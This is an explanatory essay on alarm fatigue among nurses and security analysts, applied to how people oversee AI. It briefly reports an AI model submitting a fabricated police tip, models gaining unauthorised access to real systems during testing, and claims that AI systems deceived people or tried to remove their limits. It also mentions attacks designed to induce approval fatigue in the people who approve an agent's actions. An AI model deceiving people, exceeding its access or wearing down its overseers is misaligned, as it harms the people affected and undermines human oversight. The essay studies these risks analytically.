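# Alarm fatigue in hospitals and security operations as a model for AI warning signals

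## What alarm fatigue is and why it is applied to AI

Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms among people who have already received many that needed no action. An alarm is any signal meant to make a person check something, such as a tone from a heart monitor or a new line on a security analyst's screen. Security staff often use "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what a central system raises after combining several alerts, but both count as alarms here. The term "alarm fatigue" is used mainly in hospitals and computer security. People who worry about AI have borrowed it because they fear that a steady run of small AI mishaps and dire predictions will make the people who ought to notice a serious one less likely to do so.

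*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015) describes a 54-year-old man who came to hospital with chest pain. Doctors treated him for a heart attack and put him on telemetry, a wearable heart monitor that transmits readings wirelessly. All night the monitor warned of "low voltage" and "asystole", the absence of a heartbeat. The nurse went to the bedside several times and found him well each time. The doctor on duty also came and was not concerned. Both thought, correctly, that the monitor was misreading the heart signal, which was so weak in the channel it used that the monitor was failing to count beats. So they silenced all of his telemetry alarms. Nobody was watching the tracings from a central desk, and nobody checked the patient for about four hours. In the morning the nurse found him cold and without a pulse.

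The cause of death stayed unclear. Staff suspected a fatal heart rhythm disturbance, which a working alarm would probably have caught, and Pelter and Drew count the silencing as an error that contributed to the death. They think the monitor should have been switched to a channel with a stronger signal. The case doesn't fit the popular picture of alarm fatigue well, because nobody had stopped hearing the alarms. Two conscientious people checked the alarms, judged them correctly, and then assumed the same judgment would hold for later ones.

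A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks for intruders. Its software collects records from firewalls, antivirus programs and servers, compares them with written rules, and raises an alarm when something matches. An analyst then decides whether anything is wrong. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed a manager at one such centre whose customer sold "drop tables", which the manager took to be fold-down side tables. In SQL, a common database language, "drop table" is the command that deletes a table of data. Every sale therefore set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that tries to slip such commands into a website. The rule was poor, but the centre could not turn it off, presumably because a real attack might contain the same two words.

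### Exposure and result

Published definitions of alarm fatigue tend to combine a cause and an effect. Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, write that busy workers who encounter numerous alerts become desensitized to them, which can lead to longer response times or missed alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, give nearly the same account, which includes a number of alarms, a change in the person, and a change in what the person does. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, make exposure the core of the definition, in which staff become desensitized after responding to many repeated or simultaneous alarms.

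The term "alarm fatigue" is clearer if it refers only to the worse response that results from a stream of alarms, and the stream itself is called "exposure". If exposure were part of the definition, a hospital could find alarm fatigue simply by counting alarms, even on a noisy ward where staff still answer quickly. Staff may also answer slowly for reasons unrelated to desensitization. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, which analyses incidents that hospitals report to a state authority, describes nurses who did not answer an alarm in time because they were busy with another patient. Defining alarm fatigue as the worse response leaves its cause open. Attention may weaken automatically (habituation), people may judge, perhaps reasonably, that the source is usually wrong (discounting), or they may have more alarms than they have time to answer (overload).

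### False, trivial and unchecked alarms

A false alarm is an alarm for a condition that was not present. The asystole warnings were false because the man's heart was beating. A correct alarm can also need no action. Lu and colleagues mention dips in oxygen or changes in heart rate that return to normal within seconds. Both kinds of alarm are usually called "nonactionable". Lehet, Lopez and colleagues define "nuisance alarms" to include both kinds too.

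Security analysts use the term "benign trigger" for an alarm that correctly matched its rule but came from legitimate activity. The clearest example in the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues is a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rule correctly identifies the old versions, but many companies have a lot of them, so it produces a large number of alarms. Whether the drop table alarms are also benign triggers depends on what one takes the rule to detect. Each sale is a benign trigger if the rule detects words, because the words matched, but anyone who thinks of the rule as a detector of attacks will call the alarm false because there was no attack.

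Other alarms are never checked. One analyst, describing badly written rules that fire constantly, said that "nobody's got the time to review all of them". Counting unchecked alarms as false would be a mistake, because some may be true and no one knows how many.

People learn different things from false alarms, benign triggers and unread alarms. A nurse who has heard many false alarms has grounds to doubt the monitor. An analyst who has seen many benign triggers has grounds to doubt that the rule's matches matter, but not that the rule works as written. A backlog of unread alarms suggests that the centre has too few analysts or too many rules, but it is not evidence about the detector's accuracy.

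### How the distinctions carry over to AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside what its makers or users intended. Most reported minor incidents really happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a fabricated tip. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter discarded the tip as spam before any detective saw it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).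 The tip would have been a false alarm to a detective, but the news of it correctly alerted anyone who oversees AI to a minor incident.

In that respect, minor AI incidents resemble trivial alarms and benign triggers more than false alarms. The match is imperfect, because a nurse can infer little about the next hour from an oxygen reading that corrects itself, whereas a harmless act by a weak AI system may reveal a fault that would do damage in a stronger one. A harmless AI incident is therefore more likely to need action than a harmless bedside alarm. It is also not always obvious which incidents are minor. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world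 systems during testing*, 2026). This was a correct alarm, and few observers would call it trivial.

A failed prediction of disaster is closer to a false alarm, because someone announced a danger that was not there. Whether AI's critics and executives have cried wolf in this way is disputed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, says that they have, while Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, treats extinction warnings as advertising for the technology's power. It is too early to tell whether many of the warnings were false, whereas a nurse can check a hospital alarm by looking at the patient. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of serious risks in September 2026, as ABC30's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported, and a few months without a disaster cannot refute them. Even ten years without extinction would not refute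 someone who gave it a 10% chance in that period, because that estimate made survival the likely outcome.

The clearest statement of the AI worry is *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. It argues that each alarm about AI is first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person, and that others correctly dismiss it given the technology at the time. After the technology improves, people struggle to raise the issue again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

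Besides this argument about false alarms, the essay makes one about small, true alarms. AI systems have already deceived people, or tried to remove limits on themselves, in ways that threatened no one, and Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers are now "inoculated against concern" as a result. They support this with examples, not measurements. They also concede that nobody knows whether the systems in some of those examples were deceptive or only playing the part of a rogue AI, so those examples can't be sorted into false and true alarms.

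The inference has a further gap. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the world did nothing about these early signs. But doing nothing about a weak and harmless system may be the right response, and they say themselves that the first dismissals were correct. Fatigue would show only in the response to something serious. The question about AI is therefore this: would many minor incidents and alarming claims lower the chance that overseers act on a later serious signal? Write *S* for the arrival of a serious signal, *A* for action on it in time, and *n* for the number of minor incidents and alarming claims that the overseers have already met. The worry is that, other things equal,

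P(*A* | *S*, *n* large) < P(*A* | *S*, *n* small).

Conditioning on *S* excludes all cases in which ignoring an alarm did no harm. The "other things equal" condition is hard to meet, because incidents may become more common at the same time as AI systems become more capable and reporters pay them more attention, and either change could alter how people react. The inequality could also be reversed if small incidents make people more alert. Even if it holds, it does not follow that anyone should report fewer incidents, because the serious signal might then never reach an overseer.

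### Three groups of overseers

An overseer is anyone whose job is to notice and act on a sign that an AI system is dangerous, or who has the power to do so. Overseers can hold very different positions.

The people closest to the AI system are those who approve the actions of an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that such requests lead over time to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the default on several subscription plans is now "auto mode", which screens commands automatically. Where people still approve actions themselves,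 the alarm is the approval prompt. A response means reading the proposed action and refusing it if it is dangerous, and a miss is a dangerous action that the person lets through.

An approval prompt is an unusual alarm because the agent issues it for a whole class of actions, whether or not anything looks wrong. Users can also switch the prompts off, much as the nurse and doctor silenced the monitor. No one on the ward was trying to cause alarm fatigue, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that induce approval fatigue on purpose.

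Officials and staff who sort incident reports make up another group. Some work for public authorities. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report certain serious events to these authorities within fifteen days at the latest. Others maintain public incident databases or review alarms from a company's own monitoring software. For all of them, the alarm is a report or flag they receive. They respond when they open it, judge its severity and pass it to someone who can investigate. They miss the alarm when they close a serious report as trivial or never open it.

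Which reports reach reviewers depends on how an incident is defined, and definitions differ (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harm and near harm. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred, so a near miss could enter the database without meeting the EU definition. Reviewers also lack a base rate, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs among all the cases watched. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Chen, Chhun and colleagues, 2026) explains that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how common the systems are and how often people report their failures.

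The public and its governments are the hardest group to fit into a scheme that began with nurses, because no particular person is assigned to watch for alarms. The alarm is a news story about an incident, or a public warning. The response is attention and political pressure, and eventually a law, an order or an agreement between states. A miss occurs when no government acts in time on a serious sign.

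Writers on AI risk have several terms for such signs. AI Impacts, a research group, records a definition of "warning shot" as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by raising concern about later ones. Neither the Philadelphia tip nor the July break-ins comes close to meeting it. A "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable. A "warning sign" is any event that increases concern. That last definition has the same flaw as the definitions of alarm fatigue that combine exposure to alarms with its result. An event that left everyone unmoved would not count as a warning sign, so nobody could ignore one. A signal's seriousness is better judged by the danger behind it than by how people respond.

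Nobody can run the ideal experiment on governments, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of sources. Laboratory experiments can establish cause by varying how often an alarm is false, but the volunteers usually have little to lose. Measurements on wards and in security centres record how people respond when the stakes are real, but a ward with more alarms may also have sicker patients and busier nurses. In interviews, nurses and analysts explain their own choices, though they may not understand them. Accident reports establish that misses happen but not how often, because people rarely report alarms that were safe to ignore. When a hospital cuts its alarms, researchers can see whether responses improve, which is closer to a test of cause. Responses to repeated storm and war warnings are a better guide to how a whole population or government behaves. Evidence about AI overseers is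 the most directly relevant, but it covers only a few years.

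## Theory: three reasons why frequent alarms lose their effect

### How a threshold trades misses for false alarms

A heart monitor's software must decide from a faint, noisy voltage whether to sound an alarm. Signal detection theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Because the evidence is a matter of degree but the decision is yes or no, somebody has to set a threshold. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, Swets (1992) treats the threshold as something to fit to the situation and purpose. If a hospital lowers it, the monitor will miss fewer emergencies but will also sound for more patients who are fine. Axelsson illustrates this tradeoff in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a rule that classifies everything with a large red nose as a clown, which identifies every clown but also misclassifies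 Rudolph the reindeer.

Two numbers describe a detector at a given threshold. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of harmless cases that do. From these come the detector's sensitivity, d′, and its criterion, c:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the criterion (c) gives the position of the threshold between them. Moving the threshold changes c but not d′, so an engineer who wants fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once has to build a better detector.

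The person who receives the alarm is also a detector. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to the oversight of AI recommendations, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change either because they tell good work from bad more clearly or because they have become more suspicious. Similarly, a nurse who answers fewer alarms may have become worse at noticing emergencies, or may want more evidence before responding.

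### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

Suppose a security centre records a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events. This produces 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the day's 10,098 alarms are true.

Bayes' rule gives this share, the positive predictive value, directly:

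P(danger | alarm) = P(danger) × *H* / [P(danger) × *H* + P(no danger) × *F*]

= (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

The result is low because the base rate is only 1 in 10,000. People who hear that a detector is "99% accurate" tend to forget the base rate and expect most of its alarms to be true. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. The term "false alarm rate" is also confusing, because some writers use it for *F* (1% here) and others use it for the share of alarms that are false (99% here).

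Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that produced a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touched ten records each. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, *F* would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. He concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises attacks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the argument still holds. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a good detector's warnings will mostly be false.

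Raising the threshold would give the centre in the example fewer false alarms, but it would miss more attacks. If the evidence from attacks and from harmless events follows two bell curves of equal width, the detector has a d′ of about 4.65. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless events, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch 94 of the 100 daily attacks. At 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch 82 attacks. Nearly half the alarms would then be true, but the centre would miss 18 attacks a day instead of one.

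### When a doubtful alarm is worth answering

Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *L* the loss that a response would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of responding. On average, a response pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

In the example *p* is 99/10,098, so responding is worthwhile if the loss averted is more than about 102 times the cost of responding. If ten minutes of an analyst's time costs $10, stopping an attack needs to save only about $1,020. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of $4.88 million for a data breach, though most attacks would never get that far. The fact that an alarm is nearly always false is therefore not enough to justify ignoring it. The alarm raises the probability of an attack about 98-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 102.

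The same reasoning fixes how much evidence a person should demand. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies it to people who check AI-assisted work, gives the standard formula for the best threshold. In terms of danger, it is

β* = [P(no danger) / P(danger)] × [(value of a correct dismissal + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

β* is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence must be if the danger is real than if it isn't. Rare dangers push the threshold up and costly misses pull it down. A person who has seen a long quiet stretch, and takes the danger to be rarer than it is, will set the threshold too high.

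Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to the losses in Aesop's fable. Answering a call costs the villagers $60, because six of them each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf attack costs them $600, because they lose three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although as many as nine in ten of his calls could then be false. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false calls, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate their rationality.

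Roulston and Smith then assume that people do not respond to warnings fully rationally. In their simplest model, the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold at which forecasters issue it, so few people act when the threshold is low and warnings are frequent. If every forecast probability is equally common and acting costs very little, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary decision rule would put it near zero. The UK's severe weather service was using 60% for its early warnings. This result suggests warning less often, though the case is weaker for rare dangers. When high-probability forecasts are rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%, because such an audience would heed only near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur. Roulston and Smith assumed, rather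 than measured, how people's response varies with the threshold.

The decision rule also treats each alarm separately, but when analysts' time is limited, checking one alarm means leaving another unchecked. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,098 alarms would take about 1,683 hours a day, or about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts. A centre with ten analysts can check 480 a day. If it picks them at random, it will find about five of the 99 detected attacks.

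The rule's result also depends on whose losses and costs are counted. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that computer users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that takes every user more than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack does. American banks also absorb most of the money stolen from online accounts, so a warning can be worth heeding for the bank but not for the customer.

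### Habituation

Habituation is perhaps the simplest kind of learning. The sensitive plant, *Mimosa*, closes its leaflets when touched, but if the touching continues, it reopens them and stops reacting. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) lists ten regularities that researchers have found in habituation, several of which are relevant to alarms. The response recovers at least partly after a break from the stimulus. It fades faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a very intense stimulus may not lose its effect at all. The fading is fairly specific to the repeated stimulus, so a different one gets a fuller response, and a strong new stimulus can revive the response to the old one.

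If alarms lose their effect through habituation, the loss depends on how often a person has met the same sound or the same box on a screen. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that the brain unconsciously compares each warning with a mental model of earlier ones and gives it less attention if it is similar. They found that attention partly recovered between workdays, and that warnings held it better when their appearance kept changing. Longer gaps between alarms should also help. Telling people that alarms are important should not help much, because a habituated person may already believe it.

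### Discounting

Discounting happens when people come to believe that an alarm is probably false. Axelsson thought that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore every alarm if most of them were false, even with time to investigate them all. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this and relied on studies of workplaces such as power stations and paper mills. But the idea is old, and he cites a 1948 source for the observation that burglars do best to tamper with an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

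On this account, how often people respond should depend on the share of alarms they believe to be true, and the number of alarms matters only as evidence about that share. A hundred true alarms should leave a nurse as responsive as before. If every alarm looks equally likely to be true, the decision rule implies responding to all of them or none, which Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call "extreme responding". They contrast it with probability matching, in which people answer about 80% of alarms if 80% are true. If both kinds of error are equally bad, matching is the worse policy in this case, because it gives the right response only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always responding.

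People can be right to discount frequent alarms and still discount them too much. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong. Yet even if his estimates are correct, there is about a 60% chance that ten such warnings in a row will all pass without a wolf. Ten warnings without a wolf therefore favour the theory that there are no wolves over the theory that the boy is right by odds of only about 5 to 3. That is a reason to trust him slightly less, but not to ignore his next warning.

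The remedies are changes that would persuade a sensible person to respond again, such as a more accurate detector or a quick way to check an alarm against other information. Explaining false alarms may also be enough. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before.

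### Overload

Even an analyst with perfect attention and complete trust in the detector cannot open 10,098 alarms in a day. If overload is the cause, response will fall as alarms and other duties pile up, even if every alarm is true, and will recover as soon as the load drops. Ndichu and colleagues define two measures that help to identify overload: the share of alarms on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in the accuracy of analysts' decisions over a shift. Overload alone leaves alarms unopened. Analysts who have habituated to alarms or who discount them may open every one and decide badly, though in practice a rushed analyst will do that too.

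The remedies are more staff, fewer other duties, software that merges duplicate alarms, and triage. Triage puts the serious alarms first, so the ones left over at the end of the day matter less.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations come apart most clearly if one imagines changing a single thing.

| Change, with all else fixed | Habituation | Discounting | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
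| The alarm has a new look | Response recovers | Little change | No change |
| Staff spend several days without alarms | Response recovers, at least partly | Little change | No change once the alarms return |
| Staff learn that the detector is now more accurate | Little change | Response recovers | No change |
| Staff have fewer other duties | Little change | Small gain, because checking costs less | Response recovers |

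Real interventions seldom separate the three explanations. A hospital that removes most of its false alarms also reduces repetition, raises the predictive value of the remaining alarms and frees nurses' time, so all three explanations predict an improvement. Habituation and discounting are also hard to separate in theory. Gershman shows that an organism using Bayes' rule to estimate whether a stimulus signals danger would display the main features of habituation. An automatic decline in response can therefore be reasonable, and the practical difference between habituation and discounting is what restores the response.

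Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from "desensitization", which is close to habituation. They studied how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to more than a million on-screen reminders, such as a note that a patient was due a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw did not affect acceptance. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after they were introduced, which counts against desensitization.

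Ancker and colleagues treat the effect of repeated alerts as a sign of overload. But they also liken repeats to false alarms, and a clinician who has learned that repeats are useless would dismiss them even with plenty of time. So the result fits discounting at least as well as overload. It also doesn't rule out habituation elsewhere, since they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

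Asking people how tired they feel may not settle the question either. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) had no effective alerts in the hospital's record system and said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This person had discounted the alerts so thoroughly that they were no longer a burden, and would have reported no fatigue in a survey even though the alerts were ineffective.

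### What would have to hold for AI overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task. Detection depends on whether the cues to a problem are accessible, observable and timely, and whether the person can notice them. These conditions must be met before fatigue can explain a missed problem. If an approval prompt contains nothing that distinguishes a dangerous command from a safe one, the person approving it lacks information, and a rested newcomer would do no better.

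Where the cues are usable, five conditions bear on whether response declines, and the three explanations don't need the same ones.

- The same person receives the alarms. Habituation needs this, because it happens within one nervous system. Discounting can pass between colleagues or harden into office policy, and overload can defeat an analyst on the first day.
- The alarms look alike. Habituation depends on how similar they appear. For discounting it is enough that people think they come from the same source. Overload doesn't need similarity at all, and identical alarms may even be easier to clear in bulk.
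- Nothing happens when someone ignores an alarm. Habituation and discounting both depend on this. Harm that comes late, or falls on somebody else, may teach the responder as little as no harm would.
- Nobody ranks the alarms well by severity. This is what makes overload dangerous, since the serious alarm may be among those left unread. It also lets a low opinion of trivial alarms spread to serious ones.
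- A response is costly. Cost raises the probability at which answering is worthwhile, and it uses up the working day. Habituation doesn't require it, as people stop noticing signals that would cost them nothing to heed.

For people who approve an agent's actions, the first three conditions are plausible. One user may see many prompts of the same design in a day, and most careless approvals will do no visible damage. Ranking is weak wherever prompts appear regardless of risk. Each response takes little time, but 100 prompts at ten seconds each take about 17 minutes, during which the agent is idle. Overload is less obviously a problem for someone supervising a single agent, which can wait, than for someone supervising several. Herley's point about who bears the loss may also apply if a bad command would mainly harm an employer or a stranger.

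The same few people may well sort incident reports for years. The reports come from different companies and describe different events, so strict habituation is less likely, although a standard form would make them look more alike. Because most of the incidents are real, these staff are more likely to learn that reports seldom matter than that the source is wrong. Overload is plausible wherever reports outnumber reviewers, particularly if an investigation takes days and depends on a developer's cooperation. How well reviewers can rank the reports depends on the information developers include.

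It is doubtful that the public or a government can even be treated as a single responder, because ministers leave office and readers see different stories from different outlets. A person's attention to a style of headline can fade, but a legislature doesn't habituate in that sense. Discounting is easier to imagine, provided that people treat company executives, critics and journalists as one source called "AI warnings", a condition the argument about Blake Lemoine depends on. If they keep track of who said what, one person's failed prediction need not reduce anyone else's credibility. Nobody ranks these warnings with any authority. The responses under discussion, such as halting a technology, can be extremely expensive, so a government would need either a high probability of harm or a very large potential loss to justify them. Roulston and Smith also note that whether someone evacuates may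 depend on what the neighbours are doing, in which case the judgement of one typical member isn't enough to predict how a whole population will respond.

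## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

Experiments that set an alarm's reliability in advance mostly use students and paid volunteers, because no hospital would let researchers make its heart monitors less reliable to study how nurses react.

### Responses after false alarms

*Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes a series of experiments on people who expected something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then learned it was not coming. They were less afraid the next time Breznitz threatened them, which he called the "false alarm effect". He then varied the spacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and people's chances of protecting themselves. He also tested whether explaining a false alarm would restore belief in the next warning.

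Fear is an indirect measure of response, because a calm person may still take cover. Fear can also fall for reasons unrelated to belief in the warning. In 1971 Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid, and gave half of them a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Judging by heart rate, people who had just finished the task were less afraid than people who had only waited, though the shock was equally certain for everyone.

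In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

Probability matching, or answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be true, can be dangerous. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who matches but can't tell true alarms from false ones will answer a quarter of each and miss three out of four real emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be worse, because the person would miss every emergency and, without checking any alarms, couldn't find out if the detector improved.

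People respond to an alarm's silence as well as to its sound. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while it is silent. In theory, compliance should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong. If a monitor never misses an emergency but often gives false alarms, a nurse has reason to doubt its alarms and can still safely attend to something else while it is quiet.

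In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures. In three of the four groups, a synthesised voice announced failures, with varying reliability. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

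| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

The alarm prone to false alarms was right 40 times out of 72 (56%). Students who had it took about four times as long to answer a true alarm as students with a perfect one, and they were slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. They still paid attention to the alarm, reporting 93% of the failures it announced and going along with only 35% of its false alarms. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge before they answered.

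False alarms also reduced reliance, even though this alarm never missed a failure and the students could have ignored the gauge whenever it was silent. During those silent periods, they still used the joystick less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses affected only reliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures caught 95% of the missed ones themselves, and still answered quickly when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable that it may lower people's trust in the whole device. The voice may also have been distracting, since it spoke in 72 of the 80 trials.

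The groups were small, with at most eight students each. The researchers also told everyone in advance what kind of mistakes their alarm would make, so some students may have distrusted it from the first trial. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how distrust of an alarm affects people than of how repeated false alarms create that distrust.

### When the danger is rare

People monitoring for danger can miss it even if they have never heard a false alarm. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in a simulated baggage check. When the share of images that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect or low-prevalence effect.

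*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because shifts tended to be larger in small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues think unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding.

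Some of this reluctance is optimal under signal detection theory. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold β* is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when only 1% do. An ideal observer with a d′ of 3 who minimized total errors would miss 7% of the targets in the first case and 51% in the second, a steeper rise than Wolfe's group found. The effect is harmful in practice because missing a gun is much worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

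Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argue in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses, which people correct if they have the chance. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people still frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their responses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. But extreme rarity may make misses much more common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time and only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

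In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found that rarity can have the opposite effect. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In another experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see more of the neutral faces as threatening. Students who played members of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

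The shift occurred even when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become less common. It also occurred when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 each to the five most consistent. However, students who received this offer shifted less than students who had no instructions about consistency.

Levari and Wolfe then worked together to explain why their results conflicted. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) concluded that the crucial difference was whether people learned if each answer was right. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged the coloured dots both with and without this feedback, while the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue with feedback and more willing without it. Their ability to tell the colours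 apart hardly changed.

The proposed explanation is that feedback changes what people monitor. People who get feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. People without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no", and may loosen their standard to compensate. Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes. This time, only people who had started without feedback widened their category, while those who had started with feedback kept the strict standard they had learned from it.

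People seem less likely to widen their definition of a target in tasks that resemble real searches. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. Withholding feedback removed the reluctance to report rare targets but did not reliably lead people to widen their definition. In the pooled data, feedback after every item was associated with a larger rise in the threshold for reporting a target.

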